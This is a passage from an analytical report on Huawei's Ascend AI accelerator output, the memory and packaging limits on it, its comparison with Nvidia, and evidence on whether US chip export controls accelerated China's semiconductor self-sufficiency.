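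Neither SMIC nor Huawei has published its yields. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that Huawei's yield on Ascend dies had reached almost 40 percent, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Those dies were larger than the 950's, and by the same rule, a 40 percent yield at 665 mm² corresponds to about 58 percent at 400 mm². Designers can also make some faulty dies usable by switching off the damaged part. The range below is based on yields of 20 to 58 percent and 5,000 to 20,000 wafers a month for Huawei.

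| Case | Wafers per month | Yield | Ascend 950s per year | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 20% | 0.9 million | 0.4 million |
| Middle | 10,000 | 35% | 3.0 million | 1.5 million |
| High | 20,000 | 58% | 10 million | 5.0 million |

The high result is more than eleven times the low one. Nearly all of that gap comes from uncertainty about the yield and how many wafers SMIC gives Huawei, since outsiders know the chips' size and rated speed fairly well.

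The uncertainty about SMIC's yield matters less for 2026, because even a low yield would cover Huawei's expected output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish about 1.07 million Ascend 950s this year, which need 2.14 million working dies. At a 10 percent yield, SMIC would need about 12,500 wafers a month to supply them, a fifth of its estimated advanced capacity.

That capacity estimate could be too high. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of American export controls, according to Patel and colleagues, and a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies inside. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the earlier Ascends. The 950 will be a better test of what SMIC can make because Huawei is running out of TSMC dies.

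Huawei is also building its own capacity. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites a Financial Times report that three fabs for Huawei were under construction and would together produce more than SMIC's comparable lines.

### High-bandwidth memory

Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, before American controls on HBM took full effect at the end of December 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline.

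Most of that stock is gone. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of it, that each stack held 16 gigabytes (GB), and that Huawei lost a fifth of its memory in packages that failed. It then subtracts what Huawei used through 2025, in about 300,000 accelerators with 64 GB each and 610,000 with 128 GB:

- Huawei's stock: 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 = 166 million GB
- Used by the end of 2025: (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million GB
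- Remaining: about 45 million GB, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses

Smuggled HBM probably let Huawei save some of its stock in 2025, so Epoch AI raises its 2026 estimate to 430,000 910C chips. It calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. To make it, Epoch AI took unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and converted them into an amount of memory, assuming a price of $15 per GB.

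Huawei's other solution was to design an accelerator that needs no HBM. It sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950PR uses a custom memory that Epoch AI thinks resembles LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory in phones. The Chinese memory maker CXMT already makes LPDDR in volume. The 950DT uses faster, HBM-type memory.

The two versions suit different stages of an AI model's work. When a user submits a long document, the model first processes all of it at once, a stage called prefill that needs a lot of calculation for each byte fetched from memory. It then writes its answer a piece at a time and has to reread its stored data for each piece. The 950PR can handle prefill reasonably well with slow memory, so Huawei can save its HBM for writing answers.

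Epoch AI adds up the memory sources as follows. The last column splits its total of 880,000 H100 equivalents according to each chip's speed.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from stock | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
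| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than two-fifths of the computing power therefore depends on foreign memory, most of which Huawei cannot replace once the stock runs out. Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026. Huawei now appears to use slower memory in half of its accelerators, although they had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models.

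The number of 950DTs China can make depends on how quickly CXMT improves. In October 2026, only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, met specifications, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, the market leader. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) takes these figures from Reuters, whose sources expected limited production to begin within two months. In one test, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

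Stacking helps explain the low yield. If a stack has eight layers and one bad layer ruins it, a 25 percent yield means that each layer succeeds about 84 percent of the time (0.84⁸ ≈ 0.25). A moderate improvement, to about 96 percent per layer, would raise the yield to 70 percent and nearly triple CXMT's usable output.

CXMT's late start on HBM3E raises doubts about the estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM, although the 950DT can probably use HBM3. A source cited in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report, said shortages of memory and other components would limit 950DT production to hundreds of thousands this year. That is consistent with Epoch AI's total of 320,000.

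### Packaging

Even with enough dies and memory, Huawei needs a company that can join them on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with thousands of fine wires. A mistake at this stage can waste parts that passed every earlier test. If 80 percent of packaging attempts succeed, as Epoch AI assumes, making 1.5 million accelerators would take about 1.9 million attempts, or 156,000 a month. The 375,000 failures would waste 750,000 working processor dies, plus their memory.

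China starts from a better position in chip packaging than in lithography. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity to stack CXMT's memory. But Patel and colleagues assume that packaging yields are lower in China than at the industry's leaders. Epoch AI assumes that packaging capacity will not limit production before memory does. If packaging limits production first, the estimate of 1.5 million accelerators is too high.

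Packaging will matter more in later generations. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970 in 2028, while SMIC's transistors should become only about 20 percent denser over the two generations. Most of the improvement must therefore come from putting larger dies, or more of them, into each package. Larger dies lower yield, and packages with more dies have more parts that can fail.

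### How Huawei's output compares with Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, equal in computing power to 23 million H100s. It expects Huawei's chips to equal 880,000 H100s, or 3.8 percent of Nvidia's total (6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range). McGuire used a simpler method. He projected each company's production from public estimates and multiplied it by the chip speeds in that company's published roadmap.

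| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei accelerators | Nvidia accelerators | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 6.75 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4 to 5% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Under 4% |

McGuire got his high case by doubling his median, so it shows what would happen if most analysts were badly wrong, but it isn't evidence that they are. Epoch AI's method is more informative because it tracks the supply of memory, and its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips. The two studies are not fully independent, since both use SemiAnalysis's work. McGuire was also arguing for keeping American export controls.

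Analysts disagree even about past production. The U.S. Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Patel and colleagues counted 805,000 Huawei Ascend chips, including those with TSMC dies. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* gives Huawei a lower share, less than 1 percent of American output, but it counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of all Huawei's U.S. competitors. Doubling Epoch AI's figure for Huawei would still leave it below 8 percent of Nvidia's.

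The highest estimates assume that Huawei has an unlimited supply of memory. Patel and colleagues thought it could then make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or nearly 4 million H100 equivalents. That would be about 17 percent of Nvidia's output, so a shortage of memory explains much of the gap with Nvidia but far from all of it.

Epoch AI also estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. That estimate leaves out accelerators such as the 950PR, whose memory Chinese companies can probably supply. If those are included, Huawei's output with Chinese memory would be about 500,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, or 2 percent of Nvidia's.

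In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year, 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. But a government that wants enough computing power to run its own economy may care more about total output than about how it compares with Nvidia's.

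### The Ascend 950 and 960

AI chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. The table gives speeds for 4-bit numbers in PFLOPS, or quadrillions of operations per second. Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second (TB/s), is how fast the processor can fetch data from memory.

| Accelerator | Available | Speed, 4-bit | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 PFLOPS | 1.6 TB/s |
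| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Planned for early 2027 | About 4 PFLOPS | 9.6 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 PFLOPS | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 35 PFLOPS | 22 TB/s |

Huawei's chips are much closer to Nvidia's in memory bandwidth than in computing speed. Nvidia's B300 computes almost seven times as fast as Huawei's 950DT but fetches data from memory only twice as fast. Epoch AI assumes the B300 costs about $40,000 and the 950DT about $20,000. At those prices, a buyer gets the same memory bandwidth per dollar from either chip, but over three times as much computing power per dollar from the B300.

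Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places Huawei's 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200, while Epoch AI puts it at half the H100's speed. The difference probably comes from the number format. The 950PR reaches 2 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers but only 1 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers. The H100 has no 4-bit mode and reaches about 2 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers. The higher ranking therefore applies only to models that still work well with 4-bit numbers.

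In September 2026 Huawei moved up the release of its Ascend 960DT AI chip by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. The chip will have 288 GB of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). A second version for prefill and recommendation systems should follow in the third quarter, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). Huawei says each 960 chip is about twice as good as its predecessor, which would give it roughly the computing power of Nvidia's H200, launched in 2024.

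Huawei may be unable to make many 960DTs, despite the earlier launch. The 960DT needs twice as much memory as the full version of the 950DT, and that memory must be faster than anything CXMT has shown it can produce in volume. Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### Large clusters

Large AI models need many accelerators, which have to wait for data from one another. Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them with a fast network. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has described this as a way to meet China's demand with the manufacturing processes "practically available to the Chinese mainland" (Huawei).

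Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's comparable system connects 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei's system delivers about 300 PFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, compared with about 180 for Nvidia's, but it draws nearly four times as much power, so it uses more than twice as much electricity for the same amount of calculation. Nvidia says its Rubin systems do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, so the gap will probably widen. The extra power use is less of a problem for China than for most countries because China has plenty of electricity.

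Huawei's approach also requires more equipment. Nvidia fits its 72 chips into one rack and connects them with copper cables. The CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, 12 of which hold the processors, and needs optical links between them. Optical parts cost more than copper cables, use more power and fail more often.

Its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 Ascend 950s. On paper, they can calculate as fast as about 1,200 B300s, which would fill 17 of Nvidia's racks. Huawei fits 64 chips in each rack, so it needs 128 racks for the accelerators alone.

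In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time, at 0.9 TB/s each. Huawei's SuperPoD groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system. Each chip can send 1 TB/s into the network, but data for a distant chip has to pass through links that other chips share. A program may therefore run badly unless most of its traffic stays between neighbouring chips.

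The SuperPoD suits mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which a model contains many specialised parts, called experts, and uses only a few for each piece of text. Engineers can spread the experts over thousands of chips so that each chip has less to store and calculate. The chips then exchange many small messages, for which quick delivery matters more than the capacity of each link. But Huawei has not published measurements of how fast distant chips can exchange data, and there are too few production results to tell how much of the system's rated speed customers get.

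Clusters do not solve the shortage of accelerators. If Huawei put its entire estimated 2026 supply of 320,000 950DT chips into SuperPoDs, it could fill 39. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 chips, or at least half of that supply, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). People familiar with the order expect it to take more than a year to complete.

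### Replacing CUDA

Huawei released CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA platform, in 2018, 11 years after Nvidia released CUDA. These platforms turn a developer's program into instructions for the chip and schedule its calculations and data transfers. Poor software can leave a fast chip idle. In a SemiAnalysis test on identical Nvidia hardware, one program for running AI models produced nearly five times as much text per second as another.

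The 910C has nearly 80 percent of the H100's rated computing power, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60 percent as well as the H100. Software and slower memory probably account for some of the difference. DeepSeek also tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

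An earlier Epoch AI article, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, describes Chinese chip software as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Running a trained model on Chinese chips is easier than training one, because engineers can tune the software for that one model and a fault does not ruin weeks of work.

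Huawei has changed both its software and its chips to attract developers. It has published CANN's code and supports widely used open-source tools such as PyTorch, Triton and vLLM, according to a Huawei press release (2026). Developers who use these tools can keep more of their existing code, and access to CANN's code lets them fix faults in it themselves. Earlier Ascend chips needed programs that arranged data in long rows for a single instruction to process. The Ascend 950 can also run programs as thousands of small threads, as CUDA does, so developers should find it easier to adapt their Nvidia code.

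The shortage of Nvidia chips may help CANN improve, because developers who have to use Ascends find CANN's faults and have a strong reason to help Huawei fix them. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for example, describes continuing the training of DeepSeek-V4 models on an Ascend cluster and getting the same training method to work with two different sets of software. But adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training one from scratch.

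### Models trained on Chinese chips

The best-known model trained entirely on Chinese chips is LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan released in 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, and uses about 48 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. Meituan reports in the accompanying technical description, *LongCat-2.0*, that it trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens without having to return to an earlier saved version.

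Meituan told the press that it had used a "50,000-chip domestic compute cluster" to train its AI model (The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*), but it has not named the chip. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, from xyzlabs, explains that outsiders inferred it was the Ascend 910C from technical clues such as the memory attached to each die. If they are right, the chips may have contained TSMC dies and South Korean memory, so the training run would be better evidence of China's ability in chip design and software than in manufacturing.

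The published numbers allow a rough check of how efficiently the cluster worked. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Meituan says that the run took "millions of accelerator-days". In two million days at full speed, 910Cs could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the cluster achieved at most about 8 percent of its rated speed. If Meituan counted each of the 910C's two dies as an accelerator, the figure is 15 percent. The true efficiency is somewhat higher, because the rule leaves out some of the work of processing long documents. Meta reported around 40 percent when it trained its Llama 3.1 models on Nvidia H100s in 2024. Meituan's engineers made the Chinese cluster reliable, but they probably needed several times as many chip-days as they would have on an Nvidia cluster with the same rated speed.

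The model was competitive. In Meituan's own comparison, LongCat-2.0 solved 59.5 percent of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro, compared with 54.2 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A company with enough Chinese accelerators can therefore train a good model, though it needs more chips and electricity.

Other developers have been more cautious. DeepSeek currently plans to use the 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run models rather than train them, according to Сизов. But its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026 (The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*).

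### Cambricon, Alibaba and the Chinese market

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce. The rest comes from companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, Biren, Enflame, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and Cambricon, whose chips are popular with ByteDance. If that estimate is right, Chinese companies together will make about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in 2026, a little under 5 percent of Nvidia's output.

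These companies compete with Huawei for scarce memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as its rivals expand. In September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised prices by 20 to 50 percent because memory had become more expensive. Cambricon's third-quarter sales still fell short of expectations as its chip supply tightened.

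These suppliers have gained on Nvidia in China much faster than one would expect from their production figures. The research firm Bernstein projects that Huawei will have about 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8 percent, down from 39 percent in 2024 (Park, in *The Great Decoupling*). TrendForce forecast in December 2025 that all Chinese suppliers together would have only about half of the market for high-end AI chips, but it did so just as Washington was opening the market to the H200 and before Beijing kept most of those chips out.

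Nvidia's reported sales roughly support Bernstein's figure. The company appears to have sold about 100,000 H200s in China by late October. Those chips would make up about 8 percent of the total computing power if this year's Chinese production supplied the rest. Neither figure includes smuggled chips or the computing power that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, so Chinese AI developers depend on Nvidia more than its market share implies.

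## Did the bans speed up what they were meant to stop?

American restrictions have probably made China more self-sufficient in chips but left it with less computing power than it would otherwise have. Showing that the bans sped up localisation requires an estimate of what Chinese companies would have made and bought without them. Critics often conclude from the greater self-sufficiency that the bans failed, but showing that also requires comparing the results with what Washington wanted.

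The answer also depends on which bans we suppose never happened. Without any of the measures since 2018, ZTE and Huawei would have kept their suppliers, and other Chinese companies would have had less reason to fear losing theirs. If the U.S. had skipped only the October 2022 controls, most of that fear would have remained.

### Customers that policy could not create

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell of CSIS make the best case that the bans helped Chinese suppliers. They argue that fear of a cut-off brought those suppliers customers that decades of official pressure had not. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (2025), an earlier CSIS paper by the same three writers, uses Huawei as its example. Huawei seemed headed for irreversible decline in 2019, but its later Pura 70 phones contained 33 components from China and only five from elsewhere.

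Nvidia's Jensen Huang has made a similar argument. In Taipei in May 2025, he called the export controls a failure, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 to 50 percent and that the controls had given its Chinese rivals determination and government support. On this view, money that would have gone to Nvidia pays for Huawei's next chip, and developers who would have used CUDA improve Huawei's software instead. Huang may be right, but he also had a commercial interest in opposing the controls.

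Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, agrees that the bans helped. "Pass on our thanks to him," he said of Trump in an October 2026 interview that The New York Times published on 26 November. *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei executives call a gilded hallway at their headquarters the Trump Corridor. Ren said that after the American crackdown Huawei became "a company of our own country". *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, had already thanked the U.S. government in June 2026.

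The thanks from Huawei's executives are weak evidence of how the bans affected China as a whole. Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier and more than a quarter of its revenue, but it gained a protected home market and a central place in national policy. Chinese AI developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have less reason to be grateful. Huawei's executives would also benefit if Americans came to believe that the bans were pointless.

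### A decision already made

Gregory Allen of CSIS argued in 2023 that the controls of October 2022 could add little to China's motivation, because its leaders had already decided after the ZTE ban to reduce their dependence on U.S. chips. Exploiting a chokepoint normally encourages the target country to find a way around it. Allen thought that by 2022 the United States already faced most of that drawback and might as well get the benefit of using the chokepoint.

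In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (CSIS, late 2024), Allen traces the ambition back further. A September 2015 technical roadmap set a target for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm production before 2020. It also called for Chinese immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the broad controls.

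Allen argues by analogy that if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep building its own. The comparison fits the government's goals better than it fits companies. Unlike a navy, which follows orders, Chinese fabs bought foreign machines for years despite official pressure. State money was also slow to reach toolmakers, which had received only 2.7 percent of the national chip fund's spending, according to The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge* (2023).

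Allen focuses on what the government wanted, while Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell focus on what customers did, so both accounts can be right. Allen accepts that the controls made companies and officials more eager for Chinese machines, but points out that eagerness alone doesn't produce a working machine.

### Who gains from each ban

A ban on a product helps the Chinese companies that make competing versions and hurts those that use it. The same company can be both helped and hurt if it competes with one banned product and depends on another.

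| What the United States restricts | Who gains customers in China | Who loses a supplier in China |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | Huawei, Cambricon | AI developers such as DeepSeek |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Chipmaking machines | Naura, AMEC | SMIC, CXMT |
| Parts for those machines | Chinese makers of valves and pumps | Naura, AMEC |

The ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, while the ban on foreign memory limits how many of them it can supply. Nobody can say from theory alone whether the two bans together raise or lower Huawei's output. The net effect on Naura is also unclear from theory alone, because it gained orders when fabs lost access to American machines but then had to replace some of its own American parts.

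### Before and after 2018, 2020 and 2022

If the bans caused the boom in Chinese toolmaking, the boom should have started or sped up after them. Allen collected figures on research spending by the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers. Their spending had been growing very fast since 2015, three years before the ZTE ban. It kept growing through the Huawei and SMIC restrictions of 2019 and 2020, and the growth rate fell somewhat after 2021.

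Allen offers a plausible explanation, though he says the data can't confirm it. The 2018 to 2020 measures frightened Chinese customers into supporting local toolmakers, which could still buy American parts and hire American experts. The 2022 and 2023 controls could add little to that fear and took away much of the foreign help. His figures leave out the lithography company SMEE and Huawei's own toolmaking, so they miss some of the work the bans are most likely to have prompted.

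Sales data, by contrast, favour the view that the bans sped up localisation. By Allen's count, Chinese companies supplied 9.6 percent, by value, of the chipmaking equipment that customers in China bought in 2023. Jiwei's figure for 2025 was about 23 percent. The two sources may count differently, and the bank Bernstein's estimate was already 15 percent at the time of Allen's study. Even so, the Chinese share probably rose a good deal after Allen's data ended.

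Stockpiling makes the timing hard to interpret. Chinese fabs bought so many foreign machines in 2023 and 2024 that some had still not been installed. Those purchases first lowered the share of Chinese-made machines, then raised it when foreign orders slowed. The government's 50 percent purchasing rule also raised the share. The bans made such a rule easier to impose, but the government had wanted a higher Chinese share since 2015.

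Another way to judge the bans' effect is to compare China's progress with its own plan. Shivakumar and colleagues note that Chinese toolmakers' 35 percent share of the market in 2025 beat a Made in China 2025 target of 30 percent. But in the 2015 roadmap, that target was for equipment used at 20 to 14 nm, and the recent gains probably came mainly from machines for older processes. China missed its deadline for immersion scanners, which went into limited production only in 2026. The delay doesn't prove that the bans slowed the work, because the deadline may have been unrealistic.

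Dates are also a poor guide because fear of a ban led YMTC to try to replace American suppliers before 2022. A simple comparison of the company before and after that year would treat this early effort as unrelated to the bans.

### Banned products and freely sold ones

China has made its fastest progress in industries where the United States banned nothing. Chinese companies dominate the production of solar cells and of the machines that make them, some of which come from Naura. Tesla opened an electric car factory in Shanghai and trained local suppliers, which now also sell to its Chinese competitors. Allen uses these cases to show that China can localise an industry quickly without a ban. They also count against Huang's argument, because a foreign company that stays in China may build up its rivals too.

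But solar cells and cars are much easier to make than advanced chips. The United States also chose to restrict products that China struggled to make, so progress on them would probably be slow with or without a ban.

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, compare more similar goods. The three economists, who work for the European Commission's research centre, used monthly trade figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for 32 categories of chips, equipment and materials. They compared exports that became subject to four rounds of American controls with exports that did not. Their main estimates are:

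- American exports of the affected chips to China fell by about 21 percent.
- American exports of the affected equipment did not change by a statistically significant amount.
- Other countries' exports of that equipment rose by 66 percent on average, with increases of 139 percent for the European Union and 65 percent for Japan.

In the short run, China replaced American machines largely with other foreign machines. Singapore's exports also rose, and some of them probably came from American toolmakers' factories there. This is evidence that China was stockpiling and changing suppliers rather than becoming more self-sufficient.

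Bonnet and colleagues also found no large or lasting fall in China's share of world chip production, which rose sharply in 2023 as fabs planned years earlier began operating. Their production data do not separate the advanced chips Washington cared about from older ones, so they can't be used to determine whether the controls held back advanced production.

The closest thing to an experiment is the 2025 ban on design software, which Washington soon lifted. Chinese designers then had less reason to switch to domestic programs, which suggests that a ban does create demand for domestic products.

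### What happened to the companies

Firm-level studies allow a closer comparison because they can track companies that lost a supplier alongside similar companies that did not. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drafted controls on 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 before the rule took effect. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported goods in the 59 controlled categories with companies that had imported goods only in the 18 dropped categories.

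Importers of the controlled goods cut their purchases of those goods from the United States by almost 90 percent, and from the whole world by 55 percent. They also increased research spending by 49 percent and patent applications by 41 percent. Among Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods, patent applications in related technologies rose by 361 percent, but from a very low base. The average rose by 0.07 applications a year per supplier, from about one application for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11.

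This is the best evidence that a ban can cause innovation, but it has limits. Officials considered military importance and whether other countries sold the same goods when they chose the 18 categories, so the choice wasn't random. When Liu and colleagues matched the companies more closely, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. A patent also doesn't show that the new product worked well enough to replace the import. The 2007 rule was far narrower than the controls of 2022, which cut off machines, parts and American engineers together.

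Companies on the Entity List have suffered more. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) followed 149 of them and found that their revenue fell by 58 percent relative to similar companies. Employment fell by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. Their ability to pay their debts did not change measurably, so the typical company shrank without coming close to failure. But the sample includes only companies that reported at least three years of data after listing, so it omits any that closed sooner.

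Researchers disagree about whether companies on the Entity List became more inventive. *Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that they produced fewer and less important patents, mainly because they lost American research partners. But *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found that those traded on Chinese stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022 applied for more patents and put more into research.

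Differences in the samples may explain the disagreement. The World Bank's data end in 2021 and include many unlisted companies, which may have had less money for their own research. The World Bank study also excluded China's lesser "utility model" patents and checked how often other inventors cited the rest. Patent applications can increase without any improvement in the technology, especially where officials reward patents.

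Studies agree more about the companies' suppliers. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that when the United States put a Chinese company on the Entity List, the shares of its Chinese suppliers rose by 3.5 percent relative to the market, and those of its American suppliers fell by 2.9 percent. Investors evidently expected the orders to move to China. The Chinese suppliers went on to produce more innovations, led by state-owned companies. Cao and colleagues likewise found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, and a fall in the fields that use it.

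These results fit the pattern in which a ban hurts the user of a product and helps its Chinese maker. They support Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell's central point that the bans led customers to buy from domestic suppliers. None of the studies measures how much sooner China will be able to make an advanced chip by itself.

### More Chinese chips, less computing power

A ban can raise the localisation rate by reducing imports, even if Chinese companies make nothing extra. For example, based on Epoch AI's estimates, Chinese companies will make AI accelerators with the computing power of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s in 2026. Nvidia appears to have sold about 100,000 H200s in China, which are about as fast as H100s.

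Nvidia said in 2023 that China usually provided 20 to 25 percent of its data centre revenue. Suppose that without the bans Chinese customers had bought 20 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output of 23 million H100 equivalents. The table shows two versions of that scenario, one with Chinese production at its current level and one with less than half as much because Chinese chipmakers have fewer customers. The 0.5 million in the second version is a guess.

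| Millions of H100 equivalents, 2026 | Made in China | Bought from Nvidia | Total | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the bans | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 92% |
| No bans, same Chinese production | 1.1 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 19% |
| No bans, lower Chinese production | 0.5 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 10% |

Most of the difference in the Chinese share comes from the missing imports. If the bans more than doubled Chinese production, as in the last row, the added production raised the share from 10 to 19 percent, and the loss of Nvidia's chips accounts for the rest of the difference. The market shares that critics often cite therefore overstate how much the bans helped Chinese industry.

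The conclusion about total computing power doesn't depend on the guess. Even if Chinese companies would have made no accelerators without the bans, they could have matched the 1.2 million they have now by buying only about 5 percent of Nvidia's output, and they would very probably have bought more.

Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad make the real loss smaller than the table suggests. The import figure is also low partly because Beijing turned away most of the H200s. But the Chinese-made total is on the high side because it includes accelerators with foreign memory.

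Chinese developers have partly adapted to having fewer chips. DeepSeek used more efficient methods to build its R1 model on the weaker Nvidia chips available in China, according to The Cipher Brief. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift among Chinese developers towards open AI models as the American controls tightened. Open models let companies build on one another's work. Efficient methods make each chip more useful, but they would do the same for a developer with five times as many chips.

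### Does greater self-sufficiency mean the bans failed?

According to CSIS, the October 2022 controls were meant to limit Chinese AI and supercomputing, stop China from making its own high-end chips, and stop it from developing advanced chipmaking machines. So far they have been most effective at limiting computing power. SMIC has improved its chips but remains several years behind TSMC. The controls have been least effective on chipmaking machines, where Chinese companies have grown quickly, though mostly in equipment for older processes.

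Defenders can accept that the controls encouraged Chinese suppliers. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that China will probably build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually. He asks whether the United States should equip China to compete in the meantime. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another American policy group, says the controls gain time and that their value depends on how the United States and its allies use it.

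Critics reply that the lost sales also weaken American companies, which need the money for research. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, estimates that a complete break with China would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year. That break would be much larger than the one that has happened. Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion of those sales, while South Korean companies would gain $21 billion, so China would not be the main winner at first.

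CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading American and allied chip companies, and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed their innovation. The AI boom may have hidden some damage. Nvidia, for example, could lose nearly all its Chinese sales and still take in more than $100 billion from data centres in one quarter.

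Huang's warning about stronger rivals concerns a later period than these studies cover. It would come true if Huawei used its protected home market to develop chips that customers elsewhere chose over Nvidia's. That had not happened by late 2026, with Huawei short of memory and unable to meet demand at home. If it does happen, the bans will have given the United States a lead in computing power during the 2020s but a stronger competitor in the 2030s. Whether that was worthwhile will depend largely on how much AI developers can do with the extra computing power before then.

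## What can China cut off in return?

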